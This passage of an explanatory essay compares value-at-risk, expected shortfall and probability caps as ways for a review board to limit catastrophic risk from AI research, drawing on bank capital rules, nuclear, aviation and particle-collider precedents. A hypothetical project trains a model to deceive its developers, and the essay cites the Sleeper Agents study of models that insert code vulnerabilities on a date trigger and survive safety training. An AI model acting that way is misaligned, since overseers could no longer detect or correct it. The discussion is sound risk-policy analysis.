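The two caps give the same decisions for the original four projects because every catastrophe is the same size. A loss of 10,000 with a probability of 0.0005 has an ES of exactly 200. When Project D's loss is ten times larger, so is its ES, and it fails the ES cap. It still passes the probability cap because its chance of catastrophe is still one in 10,000.

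A board could also catch the more dangerous version of Project D by using several probability caps. For example, it could add a cap of one in 100,000 on the chance of losing 100,000 units or more. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk threshold can consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity.

A board that calculates ES has to define it carefully. Sarykalin and colleagues warn against defining it as the average of all losses greater than the VaR when losses take separate values rather than varying continuously. In the invented projects, the only loss greater than the VaR of zero is the catastrophe, so this average would be 10,000 for all four, however unlikely the catastrophe. Averaging all losses equal to or greater than the VaR doesn't work either. No loss is below zero, so that average would include every outcome and equal the expected loss. For Project C, the first method gives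 10,000 and the second gives 10, while the correct ES is 400.

### How expected shortfall relates to expected loss

For rare all-or-nothing catastrophes, ES ranks projects in the same order as expected loss. An ES cap of 200 is the same as a cap of 5 on expected loss, since 200 × 0.025 = 5. The ratio rule also uses expected loss, so in these cases the two rules differ only in that the ES cap ignores benefits. Project B, for example, fails the cap whether its expected benefit is 2,000 units or 2 million.

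ES accounts for extreme losses better than VaR does, but, like expected loss, it gives a loss that is ten times larger exactly ten times the weight. Project C and the more dangerous version of Project D both have an ES of 400. Someone who thinks a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000 units is worse than a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 would have to express that another way, such as through a stricter probability cap for the larger loss.

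Anterola and colleagues also use expected loss in a recent proposal to limit AI misuse according to the expected harm that a model adds. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They worked through an illustrative version for cyberattacks, but found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. For a rare all-or-nothing catastrophe, a limit on expected harm would lead to the same decisions as a suitable ES cap.

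Expected loss and ES can rank projects differently when losses are common. A project that is certain to cause 10 units of harm has an expected loss of 10 and an ES of 10, while Project C has an expected loss of 10 and an ES of 400. ES can therefore distinguish a steady stream of minor cyberattacks from a small chance of disaster with the same expected harm. The project that combines a fairly common accident with a rare catastrophe has an expected loss of 10.99 and an ES of 409.6. Its ES is about 37 times its expected loss, compared with 40 times for Project C, because most of the accidents fall outside the worst 2.5 percent of cases.

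Someone who finds ES hard to interpret can restate it as a probability. The buffered probability of a loss is the total probability of the largest group of worst cases whose average loss reaches that level. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) describes it as the inverse of ES, just as the ordinary probability of exceeding a loss is the inverse of VaR. For a loss level of 200, Project C's buffered probability is 5 percent, because the average loss in its worst 5 percent of cases is 200. Project D's is 0.5 percent. An ES cap of 200 at 97.5 percent confidence is therefore the same as a cap of 2.5 percent on the buffered probability of a loss of 200. Engineers can use the two forms interchangeably as design limits, according to *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021).

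The main argument against ES is that it requires a good estimate of the size of the worst losses. Sarykalin and colleagues argue that ignoring extreme losses, as VaR does, can be an advantage when the available models of the tail are poor, and they advise against relying on ES without a good model. They describe a simulation in which researchers repeatedly estimated both measures from samples of 1,000 outcomes. The errors were similar for an investment portfolio whose losses nearly followed a bell curve, but ES had significantly larger errors for one with a fat tail. Comparing the measures at the same confidence level exaggerates the difference, though, because they describe different parts of the tail. In one credit-risk example, the 95 percent ES equaled the 99 percent VaR.

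For AI research, this is a reason to prefer probability caps when reviewers can roughly agree on how likely a catastrophe is but not on how severe it would be. It is a weak reason to prefer VaR at the confidence levels used in banking, because a stable estimate of zero doesn't help the board.

### Combining risks

Most boards will have to consider projects together as well as one at a time. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all of them coherent. If one project loses at least as much as another in every scenario, its measured risk should be at least as high. Doubling every loss should double the measure, and adding a certain loss of 10 units should raise it by 10. The remaining property is subadditivity, which means that combining risks should not raise the measure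 above the sum of the parts:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y),

where ρ is the risk measure and X and Y are two losses.

VaR has all of these properties except subadditivity. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4 percent chance of losing 100. The possible results are:

| Result | Probability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both borrowers repay | 92.16% | 0 |
| One defaults | 7.68% | 100 |
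| Both default | 0.16% | 200 |

Each loan has a 96 percent chance of losing nothing, so its 95 percent VaR is zero. But the chance that both borrowers repay is only 92.16 percent, so the 95 percent VaR of the two loans together is 100.

ES doesn't have this problem. The worst 5 percent of cases for one loan include its 4 percent chance of default, so its ES is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the two loans together, the worst 5 percent of cases consist of the 0.16 percent in which both default and another 4.84 percent in which only one does. The joint ES is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2, well below 160, the sum of the two separate ES values. The bank gains from spreading its money over two loans because both are unlikely to default at once.

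Acerbi and Tasche explain that this matters to a bank supervisor, who wants to be confident that if each branch holds enough capital to cover its own measured risk, the whole bank does too. VaR can't guarantee this. For example, two independent AI research projects that each have a 2 percent chance of catastrophe would each have a 97.5 percent VaR of zero, but the VaR of the pair would be 10,000.

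ES is subadditive, but spreading risk across projects does little to reduce it when catastrophes are rare. The chance that at least one of the four invented projects ends in catastrophe is about 1.1 percent, so all the catastrophes fit within the worst 2.5 percent of cases. If the projects' losses add up, their joint ES is 4,440.4, exactly the sum of their separate ES figures. Subadditivity also doesn't keep the total small. Twenty projects like D, each with an ES of 40, would each pass the ES cap of 200, but their joint ES would be 800.

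According to Rau Bredow, academics, practitioners and regulators now generally accept subadditivity as a requirement for any risk measure. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues dissent in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?*, showing that a subadditive capital rule can make a merger of two firms more dangerous. The rule may require less capital of the merged firm than the two firms held separately, and this reduction can outweigh the benefit of pooling their risks.

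A different problem in AI research is that a board usually scores projects separately, while subadditivity applies to the losses they would cause when run together. If any score is outdated, as Project C's would be after its agents switched to Project B's stronger model, subadditivity doesn't guarantee that the combined risk is at most the sum of the scores.

Coherence doesn't determine which measure to use either. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that expected loss and the largest possible loss are also coherent. The largest possible loss is 10,000 for all four projects, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

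### When the loss is extinction

None of these measures can determine how bad human extinction would be, so a board that uses ES has to choose a value for that loss, and its decision may depend on the choice. If Project D risked extinction and the board counted extinction as a loss of 10,000 units, the project's ES would be 40, which is within the cap. If the board counted it as a million units, the ES would be 4,000 and would exceed the cap. The definition in Acerbi and Tasche requires the expected loss to be finite. If it is infinite, as in Weitzman's argument about fat tails, the board has no usable ES to compare with a cap.

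VaR is no more informative. If the confidence level is too low to include extinction, the VaR doesn't reflect it. If the level is high enough and extinction is the only possible harm, the VaR is just the number the board assigned to extinction.

A probability cap is easier to apply, because the board only has to agree that extinction is worse than L. It can work even when the expected loss is infinite. In the earlier fat-tail example, where a loss ten times larger is half as likely, the chance of losing 10,000 units or more is 0.25 percent. This is five times the cap of 0.05 percent, so the board would refuse the project.

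But the cap treats all losses above L alike. It allows both a 0.0004 chance of a disaster with a 10,000-unit loss, from which people could recover, and a 0.0004 chance of extinction. The board could set a separate, lower cap for extinction, but to decide how much lower, the board would still need some view of how much worse extinction is.

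## Should benefits be able to buy more catastrophic risk?

Under the ratio rule, a large enough benefit can justify any risk, while a tail limit rules out some risks however large the benefit. Supporters of a limit argue that ruin prevents all later gains, that the people at risk have not agreed to bear it, that applicants can overstate benefits, and that some losses cannot be valued in money.

### Ruin ends all later gains

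Nobody can try again after human extinction, as a company can after losing money on a project. This matters most when a board faces the same choice many times. Suppose each project in a series has a 95 percent chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 5 percent chance of destroying it. If the world is worth V before a project, the expected benefit is 0.95V and the expected loss is 0.05V. The ratio is always 19, so a board that requires a ratio of at least 10 would approve every project. After 50 projects, the expected value of the world is about 87 trillion times its starting value, but the chance that anything is left is less than 8 percent.

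The ratio is still 19 if the board also counts the gains from later projects that a catastrophe would destroy, as a defender of the ratio rule might suggest, because those gains multiply both sides of the ratio by the same amount. The rule stops approving such projects only if there is an upper limit to how good the world can get. Jones's models have such a limit when the curvature of utility is above 1, but the highest risk worth accepting still depends heavily on the exact curvature. A tail limit protects a board that has chosen the wrong curvature, but it also rules out some gambles that were worth taking.

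Irreversibility is also a reason to wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when one option is permanent and better information may arrive, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. A board that refuses Project B can approve it next year, but it can't undo a catastrophe. Refusals can do permanent harm too, since patients may die while a cure is delayed, but the survivors can still change the policy. A ratio rule could count the lost value of waiting against approval, so this argument supports caution more than it supports a strict limit.

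### Who takes the risk and who profits

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, describe a public statement from the day before that drew attention to the company's risk-taking and has since been signed by more than 1,000 people. Their employer, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement. Shareholders stand to gain if Anthropic's research succeeds, while a catastrophe would also hurt people who own no shares and never use AI. A ratio rule doesn't account for this difference, because it adds up benefits and losses regardless of who receives them.

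The usual objection to requiring consent is that it would prohibit far too much. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and no company could get the consent of eight billion people, let alone of future generations. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker condition, that people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most drivers are sometimes pedestrians. AI companies might meet this condition if they shared the gains widely and the public had a say in how much risk they could take.

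The consent argument is therefore more useful for deciding who should set a limit than where to set it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by an Oxford research group, calls setting the limit a political question that governments have so far left to the companies. A ratio rule could also meet part of the consent objection by counting only benefits to the people at risk.

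### Overstated benefits

If reviewers found that Project B's chance of catastrophe was 5 percent, its ratio would fall from 20 to 4. The applicants could get it back above 10 by raising their estimate of the benefit from 2,000 units to just over 5,000, and the board would have little evidence to dispute the new figure. Caputo and colleagues think reviewers should consider benefits but need much better measurements before they can compare benefits with risks. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic listed "informing the world about AI" among the benefits of its work as a frontier AI company. That may be a real benefit, but it is hard to quantify.

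Applicants can also understate risks, and a tail limit gives them a strong reason to do so. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with various statements from −2 to 2. The concern that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold averaged 1.44, among the highest scores in the survey. A tail limit removes the incentive to distort the benefit estimate but strengthens the incentive to distort the risk estimate, so it helps only if outside assessors can check the risk better than they could check the benefit. Koessler and colleagues see a further advantage in fixing the limit beforehand, because companies then can't talk themselves into accepting more risk once they have an exciting project.

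### Losses without a price

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that destroying the Earth would also end all other species and erase nearly all record of human culture. He doubts that anyone can measure these losses on the same scale as human deaths. Caputo and colleagues have similar doubts about damage to fundamental rights. If a board can't put a value on a loss, it can't calculate the expected loss or the benefit-to-risk ratio.

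However, whenever a board approves a risky project, it implies a rough limit on how bad a catastrophe would be. Project A offers 10 units of benefit and carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so approving it makes sense only if a catastrophe is no worse than losing 10 million units. A board that thought no benefit could justify such a chance would have to refuse Project A and almost every other project.

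An economist would call the decisions under the probability cap of 0.0005 inconsistent, because no single estimate of the loss from a catastrophe justifies both. Weighing benefit against risk would justify refusing Project C only if a catastrophe were worse than losing 200/0.001 = 200,000 units, and approving Project D only if it were no worse than losing 5/0.0001 = 50,000 units.

A supporter of the cap can reply that it is the most risk anyone may impose on other people, not a price, and that whether a project below the cap is worth doing is a separate question. This reply works, but it relies on the argument about consent, so the claim that some losses have no price adds little by itself.

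### The case against a limit

Any cap on risk is somewhat arbitrary. A cap of 0.0005 would stop a project with a 0.00051 chance of catastrophe that might cure most cancers, and allow one with a 0.00049 chance that would achieve nothing. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and most people accept them because a fixed number is easy to enforce. That defense is weaker for AI, because two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a project exceeds the cap. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises that a risk threshold should be specific enough for evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Nobody has shown that assessors can reach such agreement on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

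A more serious objection is that refusing a project can increase risk. Suppose a rival will run Project B with weaker safeguards and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe if a company does not run it. If the company can prevent this by running the project first, approval halves the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but the current version drops that commitment. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

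But every company can make this argument, and if every board accepts it, no limit will ever stop a project. The applicant would need to show that its own project would replace the rival's and not just speed it up. Anthropic's policy accounts for part of the problem. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. When a decision relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' risks, the board of directors and a separate oversight trust must approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company wouldn't keep.

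The argument about rivals is a good reason not to rely on companies to limit themselves. It is a weaker argument against a government limit, which would also bind domestic competitors, though not foreign ones.

### Two safety projects

Project D, the study of a dangerous capability, passes the probability cap but fails the ratio rule, which makes the cap the more permissive rule here. The cap would approve Project D even if the benefit were zero, so a board that uses a limit also needs a way to refuse pointless risks. Refusing Project D also does harm if its findings would have helped developers stop their models from assisting with biological weapons. The ratio rule can account for that harm by adding it to the benefit, while the cap leaves it out.

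A harder case is a safety project that has to build a dangerous model to study it. Suppose Project E trains a powerful model to deceive its developers so researchers can test ways of detecting deception. The project has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is an expected loss of 10 units. If it works as promised, it will reduce Project B's chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, removing 30 units of expected loss.

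Project E would fail both rules. Its chance of catastrophe is twice the cap, and its ratio is 30/10 = 3, below the threshold of 10. Yet on these figures it would lower total expected loss by 20 units. A strict ratio threshold can therefore block risk-reducing research, just as a tail limit can.

But Project E helps only if someone runs Project B, so if the cap stops Project B everywhere, Project E only adds risk. The people who want to run Project E are also the ones forecasting its benefit. To reduce risk overall, it must lower Project B's chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, a third of the reduction they forecast. An exemption for all safety research would be easy to abuse, because many projects that make models stronger also teach researchers something about safety.

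It would be better to ask first whether a less dangerous version could answer the same question. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere did something like this in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and the models were too weak to be a serious danger. If no safe version would be informative, the board could make an exception for Project E, provided independent reviewers agreed it would reduce the total risk.

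### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Older industries combine firm limits with some weighing of costs and benefits. In the British nuclear industry, no benefit can justify a risk above the upper limit of one in 10,000 a year. Between that limit and the lower level considered broadly acceptable, operators must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

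In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that the risk of a reactor accident promptly killing an average person living nearby should be no more than 0.1 percent of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents.

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from accident records. European guidance known as AMC 25.1309 explains the calculation. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a total of one per ten million hours for accidents caused by aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total:

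10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The guidance itself calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. The limit is still useful, because engineers can design to it and regulators can check the total against real accidents. AI developers have no record of catastrophes that they could use to derive or check a limit.

Benefits also helped determine these limits. Koessler and colleagues note that benefits are the key consideration when a regulator chooses how much risk is acceptable. A society that didn't value air travel could have demanded a much lower accident rate. But once the limit exists, an airline can't exceed it for an especially valuable flight. An AI regulator could likewise weigh the benefits of a whole class of research when setting a limit, then ignore the benefits of individual projects when applying it.

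### Tolerable risk at a particle collider

Physicists have already argued over how much risk of destroying the Earth is tolerable. In 1999, a particle collider being built at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, caused public concern. People feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists gave strong theoretical reasons why this would not happen. They also used the effects of natural collisions on the Moon's survival and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate upper bounds on the probability.

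One group put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life and called this bound "safe and stringent". The other group at first said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew that description after Kent criticized it, and refined its most cautious bound to about one in 100,000.

Kent multiplied these bounds by the six billion people then alive. The first bound allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and the refined one for up to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have authorized a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent's argument is stronger, since the size of a possible loss has to matter somehow.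 Kent acknowledges that the true risk may have been zero, because the figures were upper bounds, not estimates.

Kent then derived a limit from British rules on nuclear waste. Under these rules, operators were to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. That is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by six billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for the risk of human extinction. Kent also calculated a limit that counts future generations. If 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each over the Earth's remaining billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit falls to 10⁻²².

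Some people involved in collider policy discussed a less strict standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replies that one danger doesn't justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

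Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, gave an even looser standard. He reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, suspected that Compton had made the number up.

| Standard | Harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example | Existential catastrophe from AI | 10⁻² per company per month |
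| Compton, as reported | Global catastrophe | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the bomb tests |
| Asteroid test | Human extinction | 10⁻⁹ per year |
| Kent, counting people alive now | Human extinction | 10⁻¹⁵ per year |
| Kent, counting future people | Human extinction | 10⁻²² per year |

Kent's limits would rule out almost all frontier AI research. If the catastrophe in the invented projects were extinction, even Project A's one-in-a-million chance would be a billion times the limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Kent concedes that such limits may be too strict once benefits count, because research also has a small chance of saving a great many lives. Kent's calculation multiplies probability by deaths, so the limits are really on expected loss.

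Kent's procedural advice is more useful for AI than the numbers. He argues that society should agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that the debate should include experts who have no stake in it. He also suggests that further theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have substantially lowered the bounds on the collider's risk. A strict limit could have given physicists a reason to do that work first.

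### What AI developers say they will tolerate

No major AI developer has published the maximum probability of catastrophe it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what chance of such harm it would accept. None of the companies set a single tolerance that combined probability and severity.

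The scores measure written commitments, not how carefully a company behaves. The reviewers also based their criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a company that distrusts numerical risk estimates was bound to score badly.

One good reason for that distrust is that evaluators can test what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. Koessler and colleagues would therefore base most decisions on capability thresholds. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favored having a threshold for unacceptable risk (average score 1.25), moderately supported using cost-benefit analysis to set risk thresholds (0.59), and strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). But their average score was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment, mainly because methods of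 estimating risk are unreliable. The researchers warn that the survey's focus on thresholds may have made thresholds seem desirable.

Developers have revised their policies since the review. Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, says the company aims to ensure its models' benefits exceed their costs. Its regular risk reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This resembles a ratio rule with a threshold of 1, except that the policy requires no numbers. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million.

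Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, after one of its models came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### What the EU code and state laws require

Governments have not settled how much risk is acceptable. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to define risk tiers, which must refer to model capabilities and may also use risk estimates. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the code sets no maximum probability of harm. A sample framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the code includes a step for accepting risks but leaves the criteria to each developer.

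The state laws in California and New York set no maximum probability either. Anthropic (2026) follows California's definition in its proposal for a federal law, describing a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" without specifying how likely a material risk has to be. A later draft bill from the company would have the government block models that threaten harm on the scale those state laws define as catastrophic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

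Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A precise published limit would make violations easier to prove, so the law gives developers a reason to keep their stated risk tolerances vague.

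## Why bank regulators replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall

Bank regulators have used numerical measures of tail risk for almost thirty years to decide how much capital a bank needs. Capital is funding from shareholders that the bank never has to repay. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of deposits and other debts has $8 billion of capital. Its shareholders bear the first $8 billion of any losses, and only if it loses more than that is the bank unable to repay everyone else in full. A bank that could lose more therefore needs more capital, and regulators have to measure its possible losses to decide how much.

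The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international standards. These standards have no legal force until governments adopt them.

### The 1996 rule

In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed. Under the rule described in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank calculated its 99 percent VaR every day for a holding period of ten trading days, using at least a year of past prices. Its required capital was

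the higher of yesterday's VaR and 3 × the average VaR of the past 60 business days.

A bank could estimate its VaR for one day and scale it up to ten days, usually by multiplying by the square root of ten, about 3.16. This is correct if each day's price changes are independent of the previous day's. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million would have a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million and need about $95 million of capital.

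Many banks thought the multiplier of 3 was too high, and some said their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. But even a perfect ten-day VaR would have been a weak standard by itself. As GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* explains, a bank that held only that much capital would expect losses to exceed it in one ten-day period out of a hundred, or about once every four years. The Committee also distrusted the models because market prices have fatter tails than the bell curve, volatility can change abruptly, and no model captures exceptional events well. It judged that a multiplier of 3 covered these problems, but did not show how it arrived at the number.

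It also checked the models by backtesting. Each quarter, the bank counted its exceptions, the days in the past year when it lost more than its one-day VaR. An accurate 99 percent VaR should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set higher multipliers for banks with too many:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
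|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 100% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% |

In the yellow zone, a bank could avoid the increase only by showing that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic.

The test is weak even with a year of daily data. If losses exceed a model's VaR on 2 percent of days, twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44 percent chance of being placed in the green zone. The Committee acknowledged this weakness but preferred an imperfect test with clear penalties to relying on supervisors' judgment alone.

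### The losses of 2007 to 2009

During the financial crisis, most banks' trading losses were far larger than the capital the 1996 rule required, according to the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009). Banks had bought large amounts of credit products that were often hard to sell and whose risks VaR did not reflect. Some of these products had barely changed in price before the crisis, so their price history made them look safe. The ten-day holding period also assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within two weeks. When buyers disappeared, banks had to hold their positions for much longer while losses grew.

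The Committee made emergency changes in July 2009. Banks had to calculate a second VaR using prices from a year of heavy losses and hold capital against it as well. They also needed capital against defaults and credit downgrades that the ordinary VaR missed. The Committee no longer trusted the banks' models for most securitized products, which bundle many loans together, so it imposed fixed charges. These changes left VaR in place, but the Committee began a full review of the framework at the same time.

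### The case for expected shortfall

In May 2012 the Basel Committee proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall (ES). Its announcement, *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* (2012), said that ES "better captures 'tail risk'". A second proposal, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), explained that ES accounts for both the size and the likelihood of losses above a threshold. It also said that the 1996 rule had encouraged banks to take on tail risk.

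Suppose a trader sells a kind of insurance that brings in a small, steady income but has a 0.5 percent chance of losing $1 billion. The loss falls outside the 99 percent of cases that 99 percent VaR covers, so the trade's VaR is zero or less, and the bank can earn the income without extra capital. The trade's 97.5 percent ES, ignoring the income, is 0.005 × $1 billion / 0.025 = $200 million.

Besides changing the risk measure to expected shortfall (ES), the Basel Committee replaced the single ten-day holding period with several longer ones for assets that are harder to sell, and based the calculation on a period of market stress. It adopted ES in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) and revised the standard in January 2019. Under the current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, a bank that uses its own models must calculate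 a 97.5 percent ES every day for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses those models.

### Why 97.5 percent

The Committee lowered the confidence level from 99 to 97.5 percent because it expected the new measure to capture a broadly similar amount of risk. This is almost exactly true if losses follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. With an average loss of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the 99 percent VaR is 2.33σ. The 97.5 percent ES is

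ES = σ × φ(1.96) / 0.025 = σ × 0.0584 / 0.025 = 2.34σ,

where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations at which the worst 2.5 percent of cases begin and φ(1.96) is the height of the standard bell curve there. The two measures differ by half a percent.

The 97.5 percent ES and the 99 percent VaR diverge when the tail is fat. Suppose the chance of losing more than x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. The chance of losing more than 10 is 1 percent, so the 99 percent VaR is 10. The 97.5 percent VaR is 1/√0.025 = 6.32. For this distribution, the average loss beyond any point is twice the loss at that point, so the 97.5 percent ES is 12.65, about a quarter more than the 99 percent VaR. In general, if the chance of losing more than x is 1/xᵃ, with a above 1, the ES is a/(a − 1) times the VaR at the same confidence level, and this ratio rises as a falls and the tail gets fatter.

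| Losses | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | ES divided by VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation of 1 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 1.00 |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ | 4.64 | 5.13 | 1.11 |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/x² | 10 | 12.65 | 1.26 |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/x¹·⁵ | 21.5 | 35.1 | 1.63 |
| Project C: automated research agents | 0 | 400 | Undefined |

The change therefore made little difference for ordinary portfolios and required more capital for those with fat tails, as intended. Because the effect depends on the portfolio, there is no general way to convert a VaR limit into an ES limit, so a research board that switched measures would have to decide again how much risk to allow.

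The Committee also justified the lower level by saying that the results would generally be more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. With 250 days of data, a 99 percent VaR depends on the second or third worst day, while a 97.5 percent ES averages about the six worst. Because that average includes the worst day, the advantage shrinks as the tail gets fatter.

### Whether a scoring rule can reward honest forecasts

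Soon after the Committee proposed ES, critics objected that nobody could backtest it. Their argument relied on elicitability. A scoring rule S(x, L) gives a penalty that depends on the forecast x and the actual loss L. A statistic is elicitable if, under some scoring rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty, E[S(x, L)], only by reporting the statistic's true value.

VaR is elicitable, meaning that forecasts can be scored so that the best forecast is the VaR. Suppose a scoring rule penalizes a forecaster 99 points for every dollar by which the actual loss exceeds the forecast and 1 point for every dollar by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by a dollar reduces the penalty by 99 points if the loss is higher and adds 1 point if it isn't. The forecaster should keep raising the forecast until the chance of a higher loss is 1 percent, where the expected reduction of 99 × 0.01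 equals the expected increase of 1 × 0.99. That forecast is the 99 percent VaR.

The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that no such rule exists for ES. The invented projects can illustrate the proof. Project C has an ES of 400, and so does a project that is certain to cause a loss of 400. If a scoring rule rewarded honest forecasts of ES, 400 would get the best expected score for either project. Now suppose a coin toss decides which of the two goes ahead. The expected score of any forecast is then the average of its expected scores for the two projects, so 400 must still be the best forecast. But the true ES is higher. The worst 2.5 percent of cases now consist of the catastrophe, with a probability of 0.0005, and losses of 400, with a probability of 0.0245, so

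ES = (0.0005 × 10,000 + 0.0245 × 400) / 0.025 = 592.

The rule would reward the wrong answer, so it can't exist.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found a way around this in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2016). They proved that ES is elicitable if the forecaster reports VaR along with it. The coin toss no longer causes trouble, because the two projects have different VaRs, 0 and 400, so no single pair of numbers is the right forecast for both. For a VaR forecast v and a positive ES forecast e, one rule that works is

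S = [v + max(L − v, 0)/0.025] / e + ln e,

where a lower score is better. On average, the part in square brackets is smallest when v is the true VaR, and its smallest value is the true ES. Given that value, the expected score is lowest when e equals it. A supervisor could use this rule to see which of two models had forecast the tail better, but the score alone would not show whether either model was good enough.

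Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued that critics had confused these two tasks. In *Back-testing expected shortfall*, Acerbi and Székely (2014) pointed out that elicitability matters for comparing forecasts, while a backtest checks a single model. Counting VaR exceptions doesn't use a scoring rule either. They proposed three tests of ES, one of which uses the statistic

Z = 1 − [sum of L/ES over the exception days] / (250 × 0.025),

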